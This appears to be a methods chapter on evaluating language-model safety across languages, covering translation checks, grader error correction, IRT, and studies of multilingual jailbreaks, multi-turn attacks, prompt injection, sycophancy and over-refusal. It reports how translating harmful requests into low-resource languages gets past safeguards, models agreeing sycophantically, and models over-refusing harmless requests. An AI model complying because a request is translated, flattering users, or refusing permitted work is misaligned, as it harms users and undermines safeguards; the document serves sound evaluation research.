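General ability scores don't show whether a model could have carried out a particular harmful request. Nawal and colleagues checked whether models could summarise each request, and the study of 61 model configurations also checked for incomprehension. But a model may understand a request and still lack the skill to carry it out. A closer check is to pair each harmful request with a harmless one of equal difficulty in the same language. For example, a request to write a message that tricks pensioners into sending money could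 be paired with a request to write one that persuades them to book a flu vaccination. The two requests should match in length, vocabulary, number of steps and form of answer.

Suppose the tester sends Model M 150 such pairs in typed Swahili. The model refuses six of the harmless requests, a 4% over-refusal rate. These refusals don't show whether the model could have done the tasks, so the tester excludes those six pairs. This table shows the results for the remaining 144.

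| Harmless request | Harmful response to its pair | No harmful response to its pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered well | 9 | 91 | 100 |
| Answered badly | 1 | 43 | 44 |
| Total | 10 | 134 | 144 |

In Swahili, the model gave a harmful response in 9 of the 100 pairs where it showed that it could do the work. None of the six pairs set aside produced a harmful response, so the overall rate is 10 out of 150, or 6.7%, compared with 9% in Hindi. If the model answers nearly all harmless requests in Hindi, its safeguards are about equally weak in both languages, and the overall rate is lower in Swahili only because the model is less able in that language. With 100 pairs, the 9% for Swahili could plausibly be anything from 5% to 16%.

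The 91 cases in the top row are evidence that the model would not help, if the responses are actual refusals. The 43 cases below them are not evidence of safety, because the model might have failed even if it had tried to help.

OpenAI plots a similar pair of rates for GPT-6 Astra, measuring how safely it handles harmful requests and how helpful it is with legitimate ones. Comparing the two shows whether a model refuses legitimate requests too often. Matching the harmful and legitimate requests within one language also shows whether the model appears safe because it lacks ability.

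The method depends on the harmless and harmful requests being equally hard, and they never match exactly. A developer may have removed dangerous material from the training data, so a model could write a good chemistry lesson and still be unable to give useful information about weapons. Native speakers can rate the difficulty of both requests without knowing the model's results. A developer that has a "helpful-only" version of the model (one without safeguards), as Anthropic does, can also check directly by sending it the harmful Swahili requests and counting how many it can carry out. Outside auditors rarely have such a version, so the harmless requests are usually their best available substitute.

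## Checking the translations and the graders

If Model M gives more harmful responses in Swahili than in English, its safeguards may be weaker in Swahili. But the Swahili prompts may differ slightly in meaning from the English ones, or the grader may make more mistakes in Swahili. Testers need to check the translations and the grader in each language before they attribute a gap to the model.

### Getting prompts into another language

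| Method | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Little per prompt, plus a native speaker's time to check it | Changes in meaning or tone, if nobody checks |
| Human translation | A translator willing to read harmful material | Local harms and local settings |
| Transcreation | People who know both languages and both countries | Harms with no equivalent in the original |
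| Native authorship | Writers who know the language and the type of harm | A matching English prompt for comparison |

Machine translation can change how harmful a request is. In the international exercise that Vij and colleagues describe, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". Helping with the Malay request is therefore not the same failure as helping with the English one. Machine translation can also save much less work once people have to check it. The Cantonese translations needed heavy editing because the software kept switching to Mandarin.

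Many language models refuse to translate harmful requests, so *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) used Google Translate on its 440 prompts. Native speakers then read all 440 in each language and rewrote any that were inaccurate. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) warns that models may also change a request's meaning, which is worse than a refusal because it leaves no visible gap in the data. The *CultureGuard* (2025) pipeline keeps only samples whose safety label stays the same after translation. This should remove requests that have become harmless, but not those that have become milder and are still harmful.

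Human translators make fewer such errors, but they usually keep the original scenario. Under the rules for the international exercise, they had to leave names, computer code and numerals unchanged. This kept the prompts comparable but put foreign names in Farsi sentences. The Farsi prompts were also written in formal Farsi, which differs substantially from how people chat. Some of the Telugu prompts were translated from English translations of Japanese originals, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second.

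*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) points out that translated tests also keep the original's idea of what counts as a harm. It instead has 25 types of harm specific to each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws. The Frontier Model Forum likewise favours tests written by native authors, since translation can miss harms that have no English counterpart.

When questions are written separately in each language, a Swahili rate and an English rate may come from unrelated questions. *Lumen-bench* (2026) avoids this by starting with scenarios in Portuguese and translating them into the other languages. Translation errors therefore can't explain its Portuguese results, but its English prompts need to be checked for them.

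Poor translation probably doesn't explain most gaps between languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found only a weak correlation between translation quality and safety gaps. A poor translation can still distort the result for a particular prompt or language, and automatic quality scores miss subtle problems, so for *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers rated 50 prompts per language for naturalness and faithfulness to the original.

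### What changes when the setting changes too

An accurately translated prompt can still get a different response from a model than a prompt set in the user's own country. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of language and setting separately for English and Korean. The benchmark has 1,235 harmful tasks about weapons, political violence, crime, and leaks of military or infrastructure information. Of these, 565 mention no particular country and exist in both English and Korean. The other 670 have four versions, one for each combination of language (English or Korean) and setting (the United States or South Korea).

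For the Korean setting, native Korean speakers identified the American references, translated the prompt, and replaced each reference with a Korean equivalent, such as a Korean military test site for Groom Lake in Nevada. They then translated the result back into English to check that it kept the original intent. A panel of three model graders answered up to seven yes-or-no questions about each response. The answers, weighted by severity, produced a harm score from 0 to 100.

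The average harm score across 14 models fell by about 10 points when the language changed from English to Korean, and by about 4 points when the setting changed from the United States to South Korea. The researchers had expected the opposite. Even Korean-made models such as HyperCLOVA X scored lower in Korean.

The way the prompts were made explains part of the difference. Most used jailbreaks, which are tricks such as role-play meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Testers had refined these tricks against American models, and they may have become less effective in translation. When Lee, Maurya and colleagues replaced them with plain requests of one or two sentences, the average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points. The five closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, but the five general-purpose open models complied more often, by 6.0 points.

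A developer that tested one of those open models only with translated jailbreaks could conclude that it was safer in Korean, although plain requests showed it was less safe in Korean. Some of the apparent safety was over-refusal, since some models refused roughly twice as many harmless requests in Korean.

The setting can also change the size of a language gap. Two Korean-made models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, were less harmful in Korean than in English, but the difference was 7 to 8 points smaller when the scenario was set in South Korea rather than the United States. Translating American scenarios would therefore overstate how much safer these two models are for Korean users. The study covers one pair of languages and one pair of countries, so the numbers may not apply to Hindi or Swahili, though the same design would work for either.

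### The international exercise

Vij and colleagues describe an exercise that compared a model grader with human graders on the same multilingual safety test. Singapore's AI safety institute led it, with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They finished the main work by February 2025, and a full report appeared on a research archive in January 2026.

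The institutes tested two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. They took up to 699 prompts per language from three existing datasets and produced over 6,000 new translations. The prompts covered jailbreaking (251), privacy (148), and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime (100 each). The jailbreaking prompts were prompt injections, which try to override a model's earlier instructions. A third model graded every response, and annotators from the institutes reviewed the grades.

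The main measure was the acceptability rate, the share of responses that were relevant and did not enable harm. It does not equal 100% minus the unsafe-response rate, because some prompts were harmless and relevance also counted. Annotators judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model had which rate. In every language, the better model's rate was above 80% and the weaker model's was above 60%. Rates in most languages were slightly below those in English.

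Differences between harms were larger. Jailbreaking was the weakest category in every language, and for at least one model, only about half the responses in Japanese, Korean and Swahili were acceptable. Intellectual property protection was the strongest category in most languages. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

| Language | Disagreement between grader and people | Other findings |
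|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | On one model, 63.7% of prompt injections succeeded, compared with 26.3% in English |
| Telugu | 15.0% | One model gave over 75% of its answers in English |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | The two models handled 65% and 67% of prompt injections acceptably |
| Farsi | 8.9% | Answers were less firm than in English |
| French | 8.3% | Over 90% of answers were acceptable, leaving aside prompt injection |
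| Korean | 6.7% | 98 prompt injections succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less | In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points in some categories |

Disagreement was most common when a response began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The grader often accepted the warning as enough. It also tended to miss Farsi refusals that didn't come at the start. Farsi answers often explain first and decline later, perhaps because a blunt refusal sounds rude. The grader would therefore understate how often the models refuse in Farsi.

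Sometimes the right grade depended on the country. Annotators in Canada graded the Cantonese responses, and some requests about copyright were harmless there. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, for instance, has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

The disagreement figures may mix verdicts on acceptability with verdicts on refusal. The French team reports that the grader and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases but disagreed about refusals in 8%. The 8.3% in the table therefore probably reflects disagreement about refusals more than about harm.

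Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the responses, not from annotators judging similar responses differently. This is reassuring about the annotators, but it doesn't rule out translation problems, because a mistranslated prompt also produces a different response.

The results come from a single run in each language, after trial runs in three languages had given consistent totals. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. In Korean, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Annotators could also see the grader's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The exercise is much more useful as evidence about how to test than about which languages are safe.

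### How a grader creates a false gap

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that the automated results looked fairly similar across languages before annotators read the responses. The Japanese team published enough detail to show how much a grader can miss. Its results for 400 responses from each model, excluding prompt injection, are below.

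| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Of these, also flagged by the grader | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable responses flagged by mistake | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The grader agreed with people on at least 90% of responses but missed about half of the first model's unacceptable responses and nearly two thirds of the second's. Agreement looks high when most responses are acceptable, because even a grader that approved everything would be right most of the time.

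Two other numbers are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags (41 of 81, or 0.51, for the first model). Specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes, which was 1.00 for both models. Together they determine the rate that the grader reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose a model has a true unsafe-response rate of 5% in both French and Hausa. In French, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, so the measured rate is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 5.7%. In Hausa, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.93, so the measured rate is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.07 × 0.95 = 10.2%. The measured rate is nearly twice as high in Hausa, although the true rate is the same in both languages.

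Most of the Hausa figure consists of false alarms. Even if the model never gave a harmful response in Hausa, this grader would flag 7% of its responses as harmful, so no model could meet a 2% limit. The Japanese errors had the opposite effect and lowered the measured rate of harm. With a sensitivity of 0.51 and no false alarms, a true rate of 5% would appear as about 2.5%.

Graders vary in reliability between languages. *BabelJudge* (2026) found that one small model's reliability as a grader differed by 23 points between Hindi and Swahili. For ROK-FORTRESS, Lee, Maurya and colleagues compared possible panels of graders using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding harmful content without raising false alarms. The best panel for the original English prompts scored 0.882 on those prompts but 0.754 on Korean prompts adapted to South Korea. The most accurate single grader, Claude Opus 4.5,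 refused grading requests for more than a fifth of the material.

The choice of grader can therefore change the measured gap between languages. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports grades from two models for the same Llama 3 8B responses, about 315 each in English and Korean. GPT-4o marked 9 English and 34 Korean responses as unsafe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 8 and 49. The gap between Korean and English was about 8 percentage points with GPT-4o and 13 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

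Many published tests don't check for this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes an Arabic study that didn't compare any of its grades with a person's and relied on an agreement figure from an English benchmark. Other studies check the grader but pool the languages, which can hide a language the grader handles badly. For *IndicSafe* (2026), bilingual reviewers checked a 5% sample of grades in South Asian languages, and agreement beyond chance was about 0.64 overall.

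### Correcting the rate

If the tester knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity in a language, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For Hausa this is (0.1015 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.0315 / 0.63 = 5%. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and shows how to calculate the uncertainty.

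To estimate the two numbers, native speakers grade a sample of responses that the model grader has also graded. Write *p* for the observed rate, *t* for the corrected rate, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity. If *n* is the number of test responses, and people have graded *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

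With 600 Hausa test responses and a human-graded sample of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones, the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points. The true rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 13%, a range too wide to be useful. With the better French grader, the same amount of work gives a margin of about 2.8 points. Most of the Hausa uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so grading more harmless responses would reduce it most. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest grading about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

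When harmful responses are rare and the grader is weak, it may be better to have native speakers grade the test responses directly. Grading all 600 Hausa responses would give a margin of 1.7 points without any correction. Reviewers could read fewer by checking every flagged response and a random sample of the others. The grader flags 61 of the 600. Suppose reviewers find that 21 of those are harmful, then read 180 of the other 539 and find three more. That suggests about nine harmful responses in all 539. The estimate is then (21 + 9) / 600 = 5%, with a margin of about 2.2 points, and reviewers have read 241 responses instead of 600. Model M's Hindi test has only 200 responses, so a Hindi speaker should read them all.

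The sample has to come from the language being tested. Correcting the Hausa result with the French sensitivity and specificity would lower the rate only from 10.2% to 9.7%, and the false gap would remain. The sample should also come from the model being tested. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of reusing one sample for two models. In some simulations the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one, and in a test on real exam questions it favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

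Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. It is 0.94 for the French grader above and 0.63 for the Hausa one. When one grader marked biology answers, the figure was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's, which is too low for any correction to make the result usable.

If native speakers are scarce, the tester can translate the responses into English and grade them again. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, regrading in translation hardly changed the average results. A difference between the two sets of grades is a useful warning sign, but agreement proves less, because a grader that accepts empty warnings will accept them in English too.

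### A checklist for each language

An auditor can accept a language's result if it meets these conditions:

1. A native speaker read every prompt and corrected any that had changed in meaning. If the speaker read only a random sample of 50 and found no errors, up to about 6% of the prompts could still be faulty.
2. The test includes plain requests as well as translated jailbreaks.
3. Native speakers graded a sample of this model's responses in this language, without seeing the model grader's verdicts.
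4. Two people graded some of the same responses, and the tester reports their agreement beyond chance.
5. The tester reports the grader's sensitivity and specificity, with the number of responses behind each.
6. The tester counts off-topic, wrong-language and ungraded responses separately.
7. For a claim that the model is safe, the whole margin of error around the corrected rate is below the limit. For a claim that two languages differ, the margin around the corrected difference excludes zero.

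If a result fails the first or third condition, the auditor should reject it and mark the language as untested. If the rejected result showed a high rate, that is still a reason to have a native speaker read the flagged responses straight away. If the result fails only the second, fourth, fifth or sixth condition, the auditor can list it as provisional and name the missing check. If it fails only the last, the measurement is valid but doesn't support the claim, and the tester needs more prompts or more human grading to settle it.

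## Measuring safety behaviour across languages

For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach sent 520 harmful requests to GPT-4. The model complied with fewer than 1% of them in English, but with 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages. Onuoha and colleagues report that *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) found harmful responses roughly three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

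### What has improved since 2023

Developers have since closed much of this gap for single requests. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Given single translated requests from MultiJail, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful responses more than 10% of the time (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). In 2023, GPT-4 had complied with 53% of a different set of requests in Zulu.

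Marx and Dunaiski's sample of 47 prompts is too small to show that the gap in harmful response rates between English and other languages has disappeared. They kept only the prompts with the best machine translations, and every model still had its lowest rate in English. A model that gave no harmful responses to 47 prompts could have a true rate as high as 6%. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 10% rate takes about 135 prompts per language.

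Multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations in which people had led a model step by step towards harmful content. The share that ended in a harmful response ranged from 41.8% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) to 70.9% (DeepSeek-V3) in Swahili, and from 52.7% to 83.6% in English. The English figures are probably inflated, because the conversations came from attacks that had succeeded in English. But models clearly have this weakness in English too, so it isn't mainly a language gap.

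Native speakers then took over the conversations. They corrected the translations and adapted each message to the model's last reply.

| Language | Harmful, machine-translated conversations | Harmful, conversations led by people |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor, and the machine-translated conversations in Zulu and Xhosa did produce more irrelevant and nonsensical replies. But the rate also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to correct, so adapting to the model's replies probably mattered a great deal. The columns also seem to cover different models, since the speakers tested three, while the machine-translated percentages match 385 conversations, or 55 with each of seven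 models.

The speaker's skill made a large difference too. In Zulu, one speaker got harmful responses in 29% of conversations and another in 79%. Swahili had only one speaker, which may be why its rate barely moved. Comparing languages this way requires several speakers for each.

Onuoha and colleagues suggest that developers have fixed the weakness that was easy to benchmark but not the one that was harder to benchmark. That is plausible, but they describe the seven models as dating from 2026, when all are from 2024 or early 2025.

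### Ten models in 79 languages

A much larger study, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), tested ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages and found higher failure rates for translated requests. According to Welo Data (2026), Migone is its vice-president of research. The company sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps.

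Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe the same test. The prompts came from existing datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and MultiJail, and covered 14 kinds of harm. Commercial software translated them, and people checked samples. A model grader labelled about 210,000 responses, or roughly 266 for each model in each language. If this is the same test, the models are at least a year old.

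Migone's measure starts with the prompts that a model handled safely in English. The bypass rate is the share of those prompts that get an unsafe response in another language. The table gives an invented example with 100 prompts.

| | Unsafe in Swahili | Safe in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Unsafe in English | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The model handled 90 prompts safely in English, and 18 of those got an unsafe response in Swahili, so the bypass rate is 18/90 = 20%. This is the chance that someone whose request fails in English will succeed by translating it into Swahili. For a Swahili speaker who never uses English, the relevant figure is the overall unsafe-response rate in Swahili, which is 25%.

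Random variation can produce a bypass rate above zero even without a language gap. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of responding unsafely to any prompt in any language. Of the prompts it handles safely in English, 10% will get an unsafe response in Swahili, and 10% would also get one if the tester sent them in English again. Real models are usually more consistent, so the effect is smaller. A tester can measure it by running the English prompts twice.

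The mean bypass rate, the share of requests handled safely in English that received an unsafe response in another language, ranged from 21.9% to 44.4% across the ten models. Welo Data's earlier account compares ordinary unsafe-response rates, which were 6 to 25 percentage points higher outside English for most models. For hate and discrimination, they rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several languages.

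The failures were concentrated in certain language families, which were broadly the same across models. Welo Data reported that the odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages, such as Swahili and Yoruba, and in Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the rate of unsafe responses in the Indo-European languages were 30%, it would be about 41% to 45% in the other two families.

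Migone found that this shared pattern is confounded with degenerate translations, which turn the prompt into garbled or repetitive text. If all ten models received the same bad translations, they could all appear weakest in the same families even if their safeguards were equally strong everywhere. The pattern also varied between models. That variation remained significant after every control Migone applied, so it is better evidence of real differences in safeguards than the shared pattern is.

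### Why the ranking changed

Migone ranked ten models using three methods of conditioning on English safety, and nine of the models changed rank depending on the method. All three methods estimate the same quantity from the same responses.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two models each receive 100 harmful prompts, 60 of them blatant and 40 subtle.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
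| Blatant prompts handled safely in English | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Subtle prompts handled safely in English | 40 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Of those blatant prompts, unsafe in Swahili | 6 (10%) | 9 (15%) |
| Of those subtle prompts, unsafe in Swahili | 16 (40%) | 5 (50%) |
| Bypass rate | 22 of 100 (22%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |

Model B has the lower bypass rate even though it does worse on both kinds of prompt. Its rate excludes the 30 subtle prompts it failed in English, while Model A's rate includes all 40 subtle prompts. The tester could instead compare the models on only the 70 prompts that both handled safely in English. If Model A fails on four of the ten subtle prompts in that set, its bypass rate falls to 10 out of 70, or 14%, and it ranks first.

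Ranking models by bypass rate can therefore reward a model for being unsafe in English. A tester can avoid this by publishing the four counts from the Swahili example for every model and language, with the results for each prompt if possible. Readers can then recalculate the rates for whichever prompts they choose.

Migone's rates are well above what Marx and Dunaiski found for single requests, and differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Marx and Dunaiski used only the cleanest translations into four languages, and people read every response and put nonsense in its own category. Welo Data describes a much wider range of languages and a grader that labelled responses only as safe or unsafe. Its prompts included controversial requests as well as plainly harmful ones. Migone's study is good evidence that translation still gets past some safeguards, but weaker evidence of how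 often it does.

### How much individual models differ

Results for named open-weight models show that a large gap between languages is avoidable. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in each language for eight models. The table shows six of these models.

| Model | English | Chinese | Bengali | Albanian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-27B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
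| gpt-oss | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-31B | 1.6 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Llama-70B | 11.9 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Olmo-32B | 4.1 | 7.5 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| Apertus-70B | 4.3 | 15.5 | 10.8 | 19.5 |

Qwen-27B and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, would meet Model M's 2% limit in all four languages, and both had a rate of 0.9% in Amharic. Olmo-32B's rate was about four times as high in Albanian as in English. Llama-70B was less safe in English than in some other languages, and *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found the same for its 22 configurations.

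These percentages exclude degenerate responses, so some are based on few prompts. Apertus-70B had a rate of 9.0% in Amharic, but it got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, and the remaining prompts are unlikely to be representative.

The choice of languages can matter as much as the choice of model. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, which complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. A tester who compared English only with Belarusian would have found a gap but badly underestimated how large it could be in other languages.

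Gaps can also appear in languages with plenty of text, and they can include over-refusal. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* compared two small models in English and 11 other languages, using 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts from a test of over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe prompts in English but 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts at a fairly steady rate across languages, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

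In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused a significant share of English prompts but no Yoruba prompts. Some of their answers did little harm because the models had not understood the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin well, and attacks rarely succeeded in any of the three.

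### Agreeing with the user

A model can also do harm by agreeing with a user's false or dangerous belief, a tendency called sycophancy. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in 38 languages. They tested six open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 33 topics, ranging from technology to illegal activities, with 150 items per topic in each language.

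The models did not write any answers. For each item, the researchers prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and then calculated which of the two the model was more likely to produce. If a reply *y* to a prompt *x* consists of *N* tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text), its score is

S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. The sycophancy rate is the share of items for which the agreeing reply scores higher. Dividing by *N* stops the longer reply from losing merely because it is longer.

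Every model was more sycophantic in the five languages that instruction data barely covers, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in the 19 high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. Sarvam-M was slightly less sycophantic in the 14 middle-group languages, such as Hindi and Tamil, than in the high-resource ones. Its training evidently helped in the languages it was meant for, but not in Lao.

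Safety-critical topics had no extra protection. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the gap between high-resource and least-covered languages was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. Several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in the least-covered languages.

The method avoids grading broken Lao text, but a model that understands no Lao will still give one reply a higher score, perhaps because its words are more common. If the agreeing replies tend to use more common words, the measured sycophancy rate will rise on every topic, which is the pattern Shah and colleagues found. A tester could check for this by scoring the two replies without the prompt. The results are a good reason to test sycophancy in written answers, but they don't show how often a Lao speaker would receive a sycophantic one.

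### English and Persian answers

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared the written answers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in English and Persian. It collected 800 responses to eight prompts between 9 and 30 March 2026, during the war with Iran. ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reports that all four chatbots were worse in Persian at recognising and rejecting antisemitism.

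ADL's *Lost in Translation* gives the example of a chatbot asked whether recent US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". In English, the chatbot identified the word as an antisemitic slur, but in Persian it discussed geopolitical strategy and rarely mentioned antisemitism. A test of refusals would not count the Persian answer as a failure, because the question doesn't ask for anything dangerous.

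The Persian answers were also shorter and less well sourced. According to Israel National News' *AI chatbots consistently fail to identify, reject antisemitism in Persian* (2026), ChatGPT provided nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian. Gemini's English answers named the war and mentioned American casualties, while its Persian answers described what a future conflict might involve. This may be because the chatbots searched the web more often for English questions. If so, part of the gap comes from how the products use search, and testing the models without search would miss that part.

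The comparison covers only eight questions, so it is weak evidence of how the chatbots handle other questions. The slur may also be harder to spot in the Persian prompt, because the Persian word is common in everyday speech while "Jewlike" stands out in English. A chatbot for Persian speakers still needs to recognise it. The ADL also counts hedging as a failure, which is easier to justify for conspiracy theories than for disputed political questions.

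### Why developers' figures and outside studies can differ

A developer and an outside researcher can report quite different rates for the same model without either making a mistake. The model's version is often the first thing to check. Marx and Dunaiski published in May 2026, after developers had replaced most of the models in the study, so a publication date is a poor guide to whether a result still applies.

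Results also depend on how a model is configured. Marx and Dunaiski used the developers' programming interfaces with default settings, so their results don't show how well the filters in a chat application work. *Lumen-bench* gave 30 models either a neutral standing instruction or one that asked for ethical behaviour. With the ethical instruction, many models scored 0% for unsafe behaviour, which left little room for languages to differ. With the neutral instruction, unsafe behaviour was significantly more common in Hindi and Spanish than in English. A developer that tests a model with its own product's safety instructions may therefore miss a language gap that could appear when another company writes different instructions.

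The choice of prompts can raise or lower the measured rate of unsafe responses. Outside studies that use public prompts, such as those in AdvBench and MultiJail, can find rates that are too low because the models may have been trained on those prompts. Developers sometimes choose requests that earlier models handled badly, which raises the rates they report.

Graders differ in what they count as safe. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* reports a test of Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on harmful prompts that mixed languages. About 30% of its responses were "confused", a category the team added because the model often mixed up languages. A grader with only two labels, safe and unsafe, would have rated 96% of the responses safe. If that 96% includes all the confused responses, only about two thirds of the responses were clearly safe.

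An auditor can find out which differences matter by starting with the outside study's setup and changing one thing at a time until it matches the developer's. In this invented example, an outside study of typed Hindi tested last year's version of Model M inside a product with a guard model. The developer tested the current version without a guard model.

| Test | Harmful responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
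| Outside study as published | 48 of 400 | 12% |
| Guard model removed | 72 of 400 | 18% |
| Current version of the model | 88 of 400 | 22% |
| Hindi speakers as graders | 56 of 400 | 14% |
| Developer's prompts | 18 of 200 | 9% |

The published rates of 12% and 9% are close partly by luck. Removing the guard model and updating the version raised the rate by ten points, and changing the graders and prompts lowered it by 13. If the outside study's prompts are closer to what the hospital's callers might ask, the 14% in the fourth row is the most useful rate for the hospital. The measured effect of each change can depend on the order of the changes, so the auditor should report that order.

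## Finding the cause of a gap and predicting untested languages

Model M's unsafe-response rate is 9% in typed Hindi and 1% in typed English. This model in particular may be weak in Hindi, models in general may be weak in Hindi, or a few badly translated prompts may cause most of the failures. An auditor can't distinguish these causes from the two rates alone, but can begin to do so by sending the same prompts to many models in several languages and analysing the results with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing.

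### How item response theory works

A student's exam score depends on the student's ability and on the difficulty of the questions. Item response theory (IRT) estimates both together from the record of which students answered which questions correctly. In a safety test, the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

The simplest version is

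P(safe) = σ(θ − β),

where θ is the model's safety robustness and β is the prompt's hardness. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If θ equals β, the model has a 50% chance of responding safely. If θ is 3 units higher, the chance is 95%. A computer searches for the values of θ and β that make the recorded responses most probable.

Most safety studies add a third number, α, for how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The formula becomes σ(α(θ − β)). With α = 2, a model one unit above the prompt's hardness responds safely 88% of the time and a model one unit below it 12%. With α = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the prompt is much less useful for telling which model is safer.

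Max Zhang, Ameen Patel, Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo extended this to several languages in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe models | 1 |
| θ | The model's robustness in English | 3 |
| δ | The change in this model's robustness in the other language | −0.3 |
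| β | The prompt's hardness in English | 0 |
| γ | The extra hardness of the other language, for all models and prompts | 0.3 |
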